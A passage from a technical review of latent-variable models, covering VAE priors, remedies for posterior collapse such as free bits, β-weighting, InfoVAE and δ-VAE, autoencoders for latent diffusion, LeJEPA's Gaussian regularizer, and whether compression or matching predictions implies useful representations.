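| Prior learned by a flow | 26.1 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 30.5 | 86.4 | 116.9 |
| Echo noise | 26.4 | 62.4 | 88.8 | 30.2 | 84.4 | 114.6 |

The VampPrior shortened the code by 0.5 nats on MNIST and 1.9 on Omniglot. The distortion fell while the rate hardly changed, so the models probably stored more about the image using bits they had been losing to a mismatched prior. The flow prior more than doubled the number of parameters but barely shortened the code.

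The method in the last row has no separate prior. Its encoder computes z = f(x) + S(x)ε, as an ordinary VAE does, but the noise ε is not Gaussian. It comes from repeatedly applying the same formula to other randomly chosen data points, so that ε and z have the same distribution. Their entropies then cancel, and the mutual information is exactly the average of −log |det S(x)|. If S halves the noise in every coordinate, for example, each coordinate carries exactly one bit. The model is scored as if it had the ideal prior. However, nobody can compute the probability of a particular z under this encoder or its aggregated posterior, and a bits-back coder needs both, so the method gives a code length but not a practical way to encode data.

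Another option is to build the prior from an autoregressive flow, an invertible function f that shifts and scales each coordinate by amounts that depend on the coordinates before it. The prior is the distribution of z = f(ε), where ε is standard normal noise. Chen and colleagues show that this model is equivalent to one with a Gaussian prior and a more flexible encoder.

The simplest case has one latent coordinate and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 3. Dividing every latent by 3 gives a new latent, ε, with a standard normal prior. The encoder's means and standard deviations shrink by the same factor, and the decoder first multiplies by 3. The KL divergence does not change, so the rate is the same. With a more general flow f, the inverse f⁻¹ replaces division by 3, and the encoder's normal distributions over z become more complicated distributions over ε. The decoder also gets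 deeper, since it now starts with f.

Chen and colleagues point out that the deeper decoder takes no more training time than using the inverse flow in the encoder. In their test on black-and-white MNIST, the flow prior reached 79.30 nats per image, against 79.88 for an equivalent flow in the encoder.

The equivalence means that a Gaussian prior need not limit how well a model fits the data if the encoder and decoder are flexible enough. The prior does affect how the information is arranged. The latents z and ε carry exactly the same information about x, but a linear probe might recover a property from one and not the other.

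### When the prior does the modelling

A better prior also removes an obstacle to copying. In the earlier example of two pixels that always have the same colour, a summary latent that stores the colour once gives a 1-bit code. If a two-bit latent copies both pixels and the prior treats the bits as independent coin tosses, the code takes 2 bits. But because the two bits always agree, a learned prior can give the pairs 00 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each. The copy then also has a rate of 1 bit, so its code is no longer than the summary's.

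With real images, if the prior is powerful enough to model the whole data distribution, z can be the image itself, as in the auto-encoding limit, and the code is still as short as possible. The latent then summarises nothing, because the prior does all the modelling. If Alemi and colleagues were right to blame weak priors for their poor results at high rates, stronger priors would let more latents that nearly copy the image come close to the shortest code length. The difference in code length between an empty latent and a full copy shrinks as decoders and priors both improve, since a powerful decoder makes the empty latent optimal and a powerful prior does the same for the copy.

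### Discrete codes with a uniform prior

The VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in 2017, has a discrete latent. The model replaces the encoder's output vector with the nearest of K vectors in a learned codebook. The latent is the index of that codebook vector, so the same input always gets the same latent. During training, the prior is uniform over the codebook.

If the encoder picks one of K codes with certainty and the prior is uniform, the KL divergence is log K, whichever code it picks. For an image encoded as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each chosen from 512 entries, the rate is 9 bits per cell, or 9,216 bits per image. Training can't lower this rate, so the KL term can be dropped from the objective, and ignoring the latent saves no bits.

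A constant rate does not guarantee an informative latent, though. An encoder that used the same entry for every input would still have a rate of log K, but its mutual information would be zero, so the entire rate would be mismatch. After training, the designer usually fits a second, more flexible prior to the codes the encoder uses. This removes the mismatch from the rate without changing the latent, just as a matched prior reduced the copy of the letters from 1.585 bits to 1.5.

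### Priors that depend on a second observation

The distribution of x alone can't determine the coordinates of the latent, so some models use a prior p(z|u), where u is something else known about each data point, such as a class label, the time of a recording or the previous frame of a video. The sender and receiver both know u.

Suppose two latent factors are normal and independent, with variances of 1 and 4 in experimental condition A and 4 and 1 in condition B. If the conditions are pooled in equal proportion, the factors are uncorrelated after any rotation, so correlations alone cannot identify the axes. Within each condition, a 45-degree rotation makes the factors correlated.

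| | Correlation, original factors | Correlation after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0 | 0.6 |
| Condition B | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 |

A prior that treats the coordinates as independent within each condition does not match the rotated latent. If the latent is a precise copy of the factors, the mismatch adds −½ log₂(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.32 bits per data point, to the code length. The original axes therefore give the shortest code, although their order and scale remain arbitrary.

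Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen extended this idea to nonlinear decoders in 2020. They proved that a VAE with such a prior can recover the true latents, up to their order and a simple transformation of each, if the latents are independent given u and their distributions belong to a particular broad family. The decoder must also map different latents to different noise-free outputs, and u must vary enough to change each latent's distribution in a sufficiently different way. The encoder must be able to match the true posterior, and the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The prior selects the right axes here because its assumption about the world is correct, and the ELBO can't confirm that assumption when nobody knows the data's true factors.

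### Isotropic Gaussian embeddings without a decoder

A recent argument in favour of the isotropic Gaussian comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task built from the data themselves. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network turns each of several views of an image, such as random crops, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of one image's views predict each other. Giving every image the same embedding would solve this task trivially, so designers add something to prevent that collapse.

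*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings of each batch of images towards an isotropic Gaussian. Its penalty, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that it suits probes trained later on unknown tasks.

Their proof for linear probes compares two embeddings that contain the same features and have the same total variance, but only one spreads that variance equally over all directions. When a probe is fitted by ordinary least squares, the error in each of its weights is proportional to one over the variance of the matching coordinate. With two coordinates of variance 1, these terms add up to 1 + 1 = 2. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2, they add up to 0.56 + 5 = 5.56, so the probe's weights are less certain. With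 a penalty on large weights, the uneven embedding also has a larger systematic error on at least one task. These two results only require equal variances. The case for a Gaussian shape comes from a third result, on probes that average the labels of nearby points. Among distributions with the same total variance, and under some smoothness conditions, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the leading part of these probes' systematic error.

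Unlike a VAE, LeJEPA has no decoder, no likelihood and no encoder noise, so its loss is not a code length. *Var-JEPA* (2026) compares the two using Hoffman and Johnson's formula. The KL term in a VAE penalises both the mismatch and the mutual information, whereas SIGReg addresses only the distribution of all the embeddings together, which corresponds to the mismatch. SIGReg therefore does not limit how much an embedding reveals about its image. The latents of a well-trained normalizing flow would satisfy it too, though they are only rearranged copies of the data. In LeJEPA, the prediction task determines what is kept, and it favours whatever the different views of an image have in common.

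The proofs therefore concern the best format for features the network already has. Rotating the embedding makes no difference to linear or distance-based probes, so the symmetry that prevents a Gaussian prior from picking out meaningful axes does no harm here.

LeJEPA works well in practice. A linear probe on its frozen embeddings reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Its training loss had a rank correlation of about 85 per cent with the accuracy of later probes, and nearly 99 per cent after a correction for the weight on SIGReg. In the study by Locatello and colleagues, VAE losses were not a comparable guide to the quality of representations, although that study measured disentanglement instead of probe accuracy.

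The Gaussian target may not be the reason for this success. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that trained LeJEPA embeddings are not isotropic. SIGReg is a weak test at ordinary batch sizes. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings, each with 64 coordinates, that together occupied only 48 dimensions, and all of these batches passed the test as isotropic Gaussian. So did 90 per cent of batches that occupied only 32 dimensions. Larger batches helped, but using more random directions did not.

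They also argue that the target conflicts with the prediction task. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction loss is smallest when images whose views disagree have short embeddings. These images tend to be ambiguous. Das and Chaudhari tested this with a stricter penalty on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Penalty | Accuracy of a linear probe |
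|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% |
| Stricter: lengths, directions and their independence | 79.98% |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly helped a little, and dropping the independence requirement helped more. They add that the optimality proof covers the worst case over all possible tasks, but natural tasks have structure that can favour uneven embeddings.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that LeJEPA recovers the true latents behind the data, up to a rotation, under two conditions that *DSReg* (2026) restates. The true latents must follow an isotropic Gaussian, and the second view must come from a latent that is a weighted sum of the first latent and fresh Gaussian noise. The rotation remains because rotating all the embeddings together changes neither the distances between them nor the Gaussian target. *DSReg* therefore aims at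 the harder goal of recovering each latent separately.

In simulations, the recovery was nearly perfect with up to 2,048 latents. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that the proof covers only embeddings with exactly as many dimensions as there are true latents, and that the more common case of a larger embedding remains open. It also reports that other penalties against collapse recovered Gaussian latents about as well as SIGReg. Many real factors are not Gaussian. An object's orientation, for instance, returns to its starting point after a full turn, and *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) finds that a target with the wrong geometry can force the embedding to distort such a factor.

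## Which changes make a model put information in its latent?

If a decoder can model the data by itself, the model compresses as well with an empty latent as with an informative one, and often slightly better. The most direct remedy is to limit what the decoder can model.

### Weaker decoders

Two independent fair coin tosses determine the colours in a row of six black or white pixels. The first toss sets the colour of the first two pixels, which the last two repeat, and the second sets the colour of the middle two. The row therefore has an entropy of 2 bits.

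| What the decoder uses to predict a pixel | Code length with an empty latent | Shortest possible code | Least information the latent needs for that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier pixels | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Only the previous pixel | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No other pixels | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A decoder that uses only the previous pixel can predict the second pixel of each pair, but it can't predict that the last pair repeats the first, so it wastes a bit. One bit in the latent removes the waste. That bit can be either the colour of the outer pairs or whether the middle pair matches its neighbours, since the decoder can then work out each new pair from the pixel before it. The restriction on the decoder sets the minimum amount of information the latent must hold to avoid this waste, but it doesn't fully determine what that information is.

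Bowman and colleagues weakened the decoder of their sentence model with word dropout, which replaces a random share of the earlier words with an unknown-word marker during training. The decoder then predicted better if the latent supplied the missing information. Training still shortens a code for the sentence, since a sender and receiver could agree in advance on which words to replace, but a decoder that saw all the earlier words would need fewer bits.

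Chen and colleagues used the restriction to choose what the latent holds. They design the decoder so that it can model what the latent should leave out but not what it should contain. Their Variational Lossy Autoencoder (VLAE) predicts each pixel from z and a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough to model texture, but an object's shape depends on pixels far apart, so only the latent can convey it.

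On black-and-white MNIST digits, the VLAE's latent had a rate of 19.2 bits per image. The same VAE with a decoder that treats pixels independently used 37.3 bits. When Chen and colleagues encoded a digit and generated it again from the latent, its overall shape survived, but the fine detail was new and the strokes were sometimes thicker or thinner. The test code length was 79.03 nats, against 79.30 for a VAE with the same kind of prior and independent pixels, and 79.20 for PixelRNN, which has no latent. (These are estimates of −log p(x), not bits-back lengths.)

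They also compared three versions of the model on a variant of MNIST that turns grey pixels black or white at random.

| Model | Test code length | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small-window decoder alone | 87.55 nats | 0 nats |
| With a latent and a Gaussian prior | 79.48 | 10.60 |
| With a latent and a learned prior | 78.94 | 11.73 |

The small-window decoder needs about 8 nats more without a latent, so the objective itself favours using one.

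The method also fails in ways that follow from its design. Omniglot characters differ in small patches more than digits do, and a small window can model those patches, so some regenerated characters lost their meaning. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Chen and colleagues tried windows of several sizes. The latent kept detailed shapes with the smallest window and only rough shapes with the largest. It also often lost part of the colour, probably because neighbouring pixels predict colour so well. When the researchers gave the decoder only a greyscale version of the neighbouring pixels, the latent had to supply the colour, and the regenerated objects were easier to recognise.

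Chen and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify which information matters, and that this differs between tasks and datasets. Restricting the decoder's window can also lengthen the code. On CIFAR-10, the smallest window gave 3.12 bits per dimension and the largest gave 2.95. Generation is also slow because the decoder produces pixels one at a time.

Lucas and Verbeek (2017) argue in *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* that limiting a decoder makes little sense when training data are plentiful, and that finding the right limit by hand is tedious. They and others changed the training objective instead.

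### Changing what training minimises

The mildest change is KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues introduced alongside word dropout. It raises the weight on the rate from 0 to 1 during training. At 0, the model is an ordinary autoencoder and can store information in z without penalty. At 1, it minimises the full code length, so annealing changes the course of training but not the final objective. In a typical run, the rate jumped early, dropped as the weight rose, and then slowly climbed again. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* warns that annealing usually works only with word dropout or early stopping, because otherwise the rate still falls to zero once the weight reaches 1.

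Other remedies change the objective permanently. The table below applies several of them to four models of the letters a, b and c, all with a code length of 1.5 bits. Training favors the model with the lowest value in each row.

| Objective, in bits | Empty latent | Fair coin with two letters per side | Whether the letter is b | The letter itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO: R + D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
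| Free bits: D + the larger of R and 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| β = 0.9: D + 0.9R | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
| Target rate of 0.5: D + the distance of R from 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| InfoVAE with α = 1: D + prior mismatch | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Auxiliary target: R + D + bits to send "is it b?" given z | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

**Free bits.** Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, divide the latent coordinates into groups and count each group's rate as at least λ nats, even when the real rate is lower. Reducing a group's rate below λ therefore doesn't improve the objective. The counted rate is never smaller than the real rate, so the objective is still an upper bound on the code length, and it equals the code length once every group's rate is at least λ. In the table, free bits rules out the empty latent but leaves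 the other three tied.

Values of λ between 0.125 and 2 nats improved the CIFAR-10 score by more than 0.1 (their best model scored 3.11). Training with the ordinary objective had therefore stopped at a longer code than the model could reach, and the allowance helped training get past that point. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of allowance, 0.01 nats per data dimension, to stop their MNIST models from ignoring the latent early in training. That is about 8 nats per image. The trained VLAE used more than that, 13.3 nats, so the allowance no longer affected the result.

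In *Preventing posterior collapse with δ-VAEs*, Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019) found the objective hard to optimise because it changes abruptly at λ. Chen and colleagues proposed a softer version for CIFAR-10, which keeps the rate near λ by raising or lowering the weight on the rate in steps of 10 per cent during training. If that weight ends below 1, the objective is no longer a bound on the code length.

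Alemi and colleagues recommend weighting the rate by a β below 1 as the simplest way to make a model with a powerful decoder put information in its latent. Training then no longer minimizes the full code length, because it counts only part of the rate.

| β | Rate | Distortion | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 nats | 1.42 nats | 2.11 nats |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.97 | 2.81 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 3.92 |

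Each tenfold cut in β adds 1.15 nats to the latent, but the distortion can't fall below 0.92 nats because the decoder still models noise that is no longer there. The extra information therefore lengthens the code by almost the same amount. The MNIST runs with a low β had the same problem at a larger scale. Razavi and colleagues add that the rate depends on β in a highly nonlinear way that differs between models and datasets, so a designer has to search for the right value.

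**A target rate.** Alemi and colleagues' other proposal is the target rate from their toy problem. Among models with exactly that rate, the one with the lowest distortion also has the shortest code. However, penalising a model for missing the target doesn't always make it reach the target. In the table, the three latents with rates of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 bits tie, because above the target each extra bit of rate saves one bit of distortion. A heavier penalty would break this tie. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018) also warn, in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*, that penalising a model for missing its preferred rate does not guarantee that it reaches that rate.

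**InfoVAE.** Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoVAE*, give separate weights to the two parts of the rate, the mutual information and the mismatch with the prior:

D + (1 − α) × mutual information + λ × mismatch.

With α = 0 and λ = 1, this loss is the negative ELBO. With α = 1, it no longer penalizes information in the latent, but it still penalizes a mismatch between the overall distribution of encoded latents and the prior. Zhao and colleagues recommend α = 1 for powerful decoders. Because the mismatch is hard to compute, they replace it with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of encoded latents with a batch of draws from the prior.

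Zhao and colleagues compared the MMD version with an ordinary VAE on MNIST, using a PixelCNN decoder. The ordinary VAE's latent held almost no information, and a classifier trained on it with 1,000 labelled images did no better than guessing. The MMD version used its latent and had a shorter estimated test code length, 80.76 nats against 82.75. They call such results "somewhat surprising", since their objective is no longer a bound on the likelihood. When the latent had few coordinates, a plain autoencoder with no penalty on the latent gave better classification than any of the regularised models, so matching the prior did not help that task.

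An objective that doesn't penalize information sets no limit on how much a continuous latent stores. Zhao and colleagues rely on the encoder's noise not vanishing. Braithwaite and Kleijn point out that the published InfoVAE code keeps the encoder's standard deviation above 0.01, which limits a two-coordinate latent to about 13.3 bits per image. The choice of 0.01 therefore sets a maximum rate, although Zhao and colleagues don't present it as one.

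**Auxiliary targets.** Lucas and Verbeek add a decoder that reconstructs an auxiliary image, either the original or a coarser copy, from z alone. This decoder treats pixels independently. A second decoder, an unrestricted PixelCNN++, predicts the original from earlier pixels and the first decoder's output. The total objective is the length of a message that contains both images, so it exceeds the code length of the data. Once the latent describes the auxiliary image, the second decoder can use that information without any additional rate.

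Of the objectives in the table, only this one depends on the content of the latent rather than the amount of information in it. Knowing the coin doesn't help answer whether the letter is b, so the latent that stores the coin scores as badly as the empty one.

On CIFAR-10, the best of these models needed 2.92 bits per dimension, counting only the original image. This equals PixelCNN++, which has no latent, and is slightly better than the VLAE's 2.95, without limiting the decoder. Auxiliary images of 8 by 8 pixels, or with 16 shades of grey, gave 2.93. Lucas and Verbeek also put a weight on the rate, and with a larger weight the latent kept only the global shape of the image.

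In a control experiment, they trained the full model until it converged, then removed the auxiliary task and continued training on the ordinary objective. The rate fell to zero within about 2,000 gradient steps, and the generated images no longer depended on z. Ordinary training had moved the model away from a good starting point. This fits the account by Chen and colleagues, in which a powerful decoder does better without the latent. It also suggests why annealing alone fails with such decoders, since annealing also ends with the ordinary objective.

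### Building a minimum rate into the model

Razavi and colleagues keep both the ELBO and the powerful decoder. Their δ-VAE restricts the encoder and the prior to families whose distributions can never match, so the rate is at least δ for all parameter settings.

In the simplest case, the prior is a standard normal distribution and the encoder's standard deviation is always 0.5. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 for every data point, the latent carries no information about the data, but the rate is still 0.32 nats because the aggregated posterior doesn't match the prior. If the means are instead normally distributed across the data with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the aggregated posterior matches the prior. The rate rises by 0.37 nats to 0.69 nats, all of which is information about the data. If the decoder can use all of that information to reduce distortion, the total code is 0.32 nats shorter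 than with the uninformative latent, so the ordinary objective favours the informative one.

For images, they use a prior that links each row's latent to the one before it, while the encoder treats the rows as independent. With 32 rows and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, their formula keeps the KL term above about 3.5 nats for each latent coordinate. They also let each row's latent depend only on that row and later ones. Information about earlier rows would be redundant because the decoder already has them, but information about later rows can help with many predictions.

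The δ-VAE needed 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, the same as its decoder alone, so the latent didn't change the length of the code. The latent's rate was only about 30 of the roughly 8,700 bits per image. To get the rate that low, Razavi and colleagues had to train a second prior that matched the latents better, which roughly halved it without affecting the encoder or decoder.

Braithwaite and Kleijn fix the encoder's noise as well, but use it to set a maximum. If a latent has d coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation σ, and its overall distribution is a standard normal, it can carry at most

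(d/2) log₂(1/σ²) bits.

Training minimises reconstruction error while an MMD penalty keeps the latents close to the prior. If the latents matched the prior exactly, the rate would be constant, and the model with the lowest distortion would also have the shortest code at that rate.

Models with two latent coordinates, trained on only 600 MNIST digits with a limit of 3 bits, had a squared error of 29.4 on the training images and 41.5 on test images. For InfoVAE, with its limit of 13.3 bits, the errors were 10.9 and 60.5. The higher rate let the model memorise the few training images. On the full training set, the test error was lower at 7 bits than at 3 or 13.3.

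### Autoencoders for latent diffusion

The main use of continuous latents in image generation today is latent diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues introduced in 2022. An autoencoder first compresses each image to a small grid of numbers. A diffusion model then trains on these grids while the autoencoder stays frozen. It acts as a prior fitted after the autoencoder, as with the VQ-VAE. To generate an image, the diffusion model produces a new grid, and the autoencoder's decoder turns it into pixels.

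The original autoencoder was a VAE with a small KL weight and a bottleneck that limited the number of values per grid cell. *Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) notes that its decoder had no likelihood-based loss. R + D was therefore not a code length, and designers had to set the KL weight by hand without a clear idea of how much information the latent held.

The small weight prevents collapse, but it also means the encoder learns almost nothing about how hard its latents are to model. *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces* (2025) describes the resulting trade-off, in which adding latent dimensions improves reconstructions but makes the latent's distribution harder for the diffusion model to learn.

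*Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026) explains why better reconstruction can come with worse generated images. Accurate reconstruction favours latents that keep different images well apart, but a diffusion model trained on such latents sometimes produces points in the gaps, which correspond to no real image. If the latents of different images overlap, points in between are more likely to decode to something realistic, but the decoder distinguishes the original images less accurately. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off when the amount of noise added to the latents is varied. The least noise gave the best reconstructions, whereas with 64 latent dimensions the quality of generated images levelled off at noise strengths of 0.2 to 0.3.

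Designers therefore cannot safely pick an autoencoder by its reconstruction error, and the full test takes a lot of compute. To check whether the most accurate autoencoder also leads to the best generated images, *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) trains a separate diffusion model for each of 27 autoencoders on CT scans alone.

### Pretrained encoders

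One recent approach uses a pretrained network that already represents images well, such as DINO, which learned from unlabelled images. Some systems use this network as the encoder and train only a decoder. Others train a compact latent to align with its features.

Heek and colleagues report that such latents carry less information, are usually easier to model and give very good FID scores, but lose fine detail. Their reconstructions have a PSNR (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 20 or less, which means a typical error of about 25 colour values out of 255 or more. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) finds a similar problem with the compact latents. Diffusion models train much faster when the latents agree with pretrained features, but it is hard to fit both those features and the fine detail into a compact latent, so reconstruction suffers.

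These latents may help partly because they tolerate errors. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* reports that RAE, a design with a pretrained encoder, still gave stable reconstructions at a noise strength of 0.5, and links this stability to RAE's better generated images. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) lists smoothness among the properties a latent space needs, since a diffusion model never predicts latents perfectly.

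### Training the encoder with its prior

The other response brings back the rate by training the encoder and a diffusion prior together, so hard-to-model latents raise the loss. Earlier attempts let the encoder learn its own noise, which made training unstable. Unified Latents instead has the encoder output a single point, then adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08. This noise level matches the lowest one the prior handles, so the rate reduces to a weighted denoising error and gives an upper bound on the number of bits in the latent.

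The decoder is also a diffusion model, and powerful enough to model images without using the latent. Heek and colleagues prevent this by multiplying its loss by a factor, usually 1.3 to 1.7, which is equivalent to a β between about 0.6 and 0.8. They also reduce the weight on the decoder's errors at low noise levels, where the model fills in fine detail. Detail then adds less to the loss when it is left to the decoder than when it is stored in the latent. Chen and colleagues used a small window for the same purpose, but here two adjustable numbers control how information is divided between the latent and the decoder. The full objective is no longer a code length for the image, although the part for the latent is still a code length.

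The prior's loss has to keep its exact weights. If it also discounted some noise levels, the encoder could lower the total loss by moving information to those levels, and the rate would no longer measure how much information the latent holds. But a prior trained with exact weights generates poor images, because its loss gives fine variation in the latent as much weight as coarse structure. Heek and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and train a second, larger diffusion model with weights that favour image quality.

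On ImageNet images of 512 by 512 pixels, this gave an FID of 1.4, with less training computation than the same kind of model needed on Stable Diffusion's latents. The comparison excludes the computation used to train the autoencoders. The amount of information in the latent was chosen for each experiment by the FID of the generated images.

Two related designs change different parts of the scheme. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains text latents together with a diffusion prior, but replaces the exact weights with simpler ones and removes the encoder's noise from the objective. A continuous latent without noise has an infinite rate, so that loss is not a code length. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) makes the encoder itself a diffusion model, because a simple encoder may map quite different inputs to overlapping regions. Gradients then no longer pass directly from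 the decoder to the encoder, so training has to update the two in turn.

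## If short codes are not enough, what makes a learned representation useful?

Language models predict each word from the words before it. They have no latent variables in the sense of the ELBO, but their training loss is a code length, and they are among the best compressors of text. They also answer questions, write programs and solve mathematics problems, which fits an old belief that compressing well requires learning something useful.

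### Compression and ability in language models

To test this belief, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public language models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured compression as the number of bits a model needs per character of text, and ability as its average score on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they measured compression on a separate collection of roughly 100 million characters, taken from web pages, Python code or mathematics papers. They chose recent text so that the models were unlikely to have trained on it.

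Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 over all areas and about −0.95 within each one, where −1 would be an exact straight line. Scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line, and rewording the prompts can shift a score by nearly as much.

The correlation depended on the choice of text, though, and weakened a great deal when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with the compression of code. They also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen benchmark questions during training. The three scored higher than their compression predicted. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) gives reasons why code may not follow the same rule as ordinary language,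 such as its strict formal syntax.

The correlation doesn't prove that compression causes ability, since larger models with more training data tend to do better at both. The link between compression and ability is also more direct for text than for images. A question followed by its answer is itself a piece of text, so a model that predicts such text better is already better at answering. A model can predict every pixel of a photograph well without producing its label, because the label is not part of the photograph.

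### Hidden activations are not latents

Benchmark scores measure a language model's output, but the representation people take from the model is its hidden activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction. Unlike a latent, an activation is not part of the message, because the sender and receiver both compute it by running the same network on the same earlier words. The rate is therefore zero and the whole code length is distortion, yet the activations can be rich, as the linear probe in Altabaa and Lafferty's experiment showed.

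The latents of a diffusion model are only noisy copies of the data, but researchers use the activations of the denoising network as features. They have to choose which layer and noise level to take these activations from. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), which works with images of plankton, fits a separate linear probe for every combination of the two and keeps the most accurate. It therefore uses the labels to choose the representation as well as to test it.

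How useful these activations are depends heavily on what the network learns to denoise. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports how accurately probes classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes when half of the input is replaced by noise. The last probe reached 81.07 per cent on a network that denoised features from DINO, a pretrained image encoder, and 4.56 per cent on one that denoised pixels. Much of that gap comes from the inputs, because a probe can already predict the class from DINO features.

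The training target also matters when both networks work on pixels. The network with 4.56 per cent predicted a mixture of the image and the noise. Networks that predicted the clean image had much more readable activations. Anyone who knows the noisy input and the noise level can convert one prediction into the other, so the two targets contain the same information in different forms.

A short code does not guarantee a useful latent, since the latent can hold anything or nothing at the same code length. Networks trained to predict well often compute useful features, but architecture, data and training target all influence how useful those features are, so code length alone can't explain their usefulness.

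### Do equal predictions mean equal representations?

The last layer of a language model has a partial guarantee that latents lack. The model computes a list of numbers f(x), the embedding, from the preceding text x, and has another list g(y) for each possible next word y. Each word's score, or logit, is the inner product of f(x) and g(y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Many image classifiers have the same form.

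*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about models whose logit differences are linear functions of an embedding. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their embeddings and word vectors span the whole space, then one model's embeddings are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. This holds because each logit difference gives a linear equation in the embedding, and with enough words there are enough equations to solve for it. A linear probe can therefore read the same properties from both models. This guarantee does not extend to a VAE's latent, because the model sums over the latent to compute its probabilities.

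The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two classifiers both assign "cat" a probability of 0.999 for the same picture of a cat. One gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the other swaps these two values. The KL divergence between them is 0.0018 nats. If the "dog" and "truck" probabilities were a thousand times smaller in both classifiers, the divergence would fall to 0.0000018 nats. But the logits for "dog" and "truck" would still each differ by 2.2 between the classifiers, so they would disagree just as much about whether the cat looks more like a dog or a truck.

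Nielsen and colleagues used this effect to construct pairs of models with almost the same predictions and unrelated embeddings. They rearranged the vectors g(y) among the labels and moved the embeddings so that each input kept its most probable label. Then they made the vectors longer, which made both models more certain of their predictions.

| Length of the vectors g(y) | KL divergence between the models | Similarity of the embeddings (1 = linearly related) |
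|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 nats | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Trained networks can show a milder version of the problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, with two-dimensional embeddings. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other they lay between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, 1.19 and 1.18, but the similarity of the embeddings was 0.55. Nearly equal losses can therefore go with different representations, although the two models' predictions also differed, with a divergence of more than 1 nat. In simpler artificial tasks, wider networks ended up with more similar predictions and embeddings, so the problem may shrink as models grow.

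The difference matters in distillation, where a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually by minimizing the KL divergence between their predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that students whose logits match the teacher's must have similar embeddings. Matching probabilities gives only a very weak guarantee, because the squared distance between the logits can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any label. If τ is 0.001, that factor is about 190,000.

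In one experiment on an image dataset with labelled attributes, a student model trained to match the teacher's logits kept those attributes linearly readable, while a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities largely lost them. Code length also depends very little on how a model ranks labels that almost never occur.

### The same picture from different networks

These guarantees cover only the last layer. Even when two networks have exactly equal outputs, their earlier layers can differ greatly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks whose layers are all linear. If the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and the second multiplies the result by B, then replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the output unchanged. The hidden activations change, and so can their sensitivity to noise and what can be decoded from them.

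*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Its complete behaviour is therefore a single image, and each hidden neuron's activations also form an image that people can look at.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15 and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew them. One network bred this way draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into standard layers, then trained a copy with random initial weights by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

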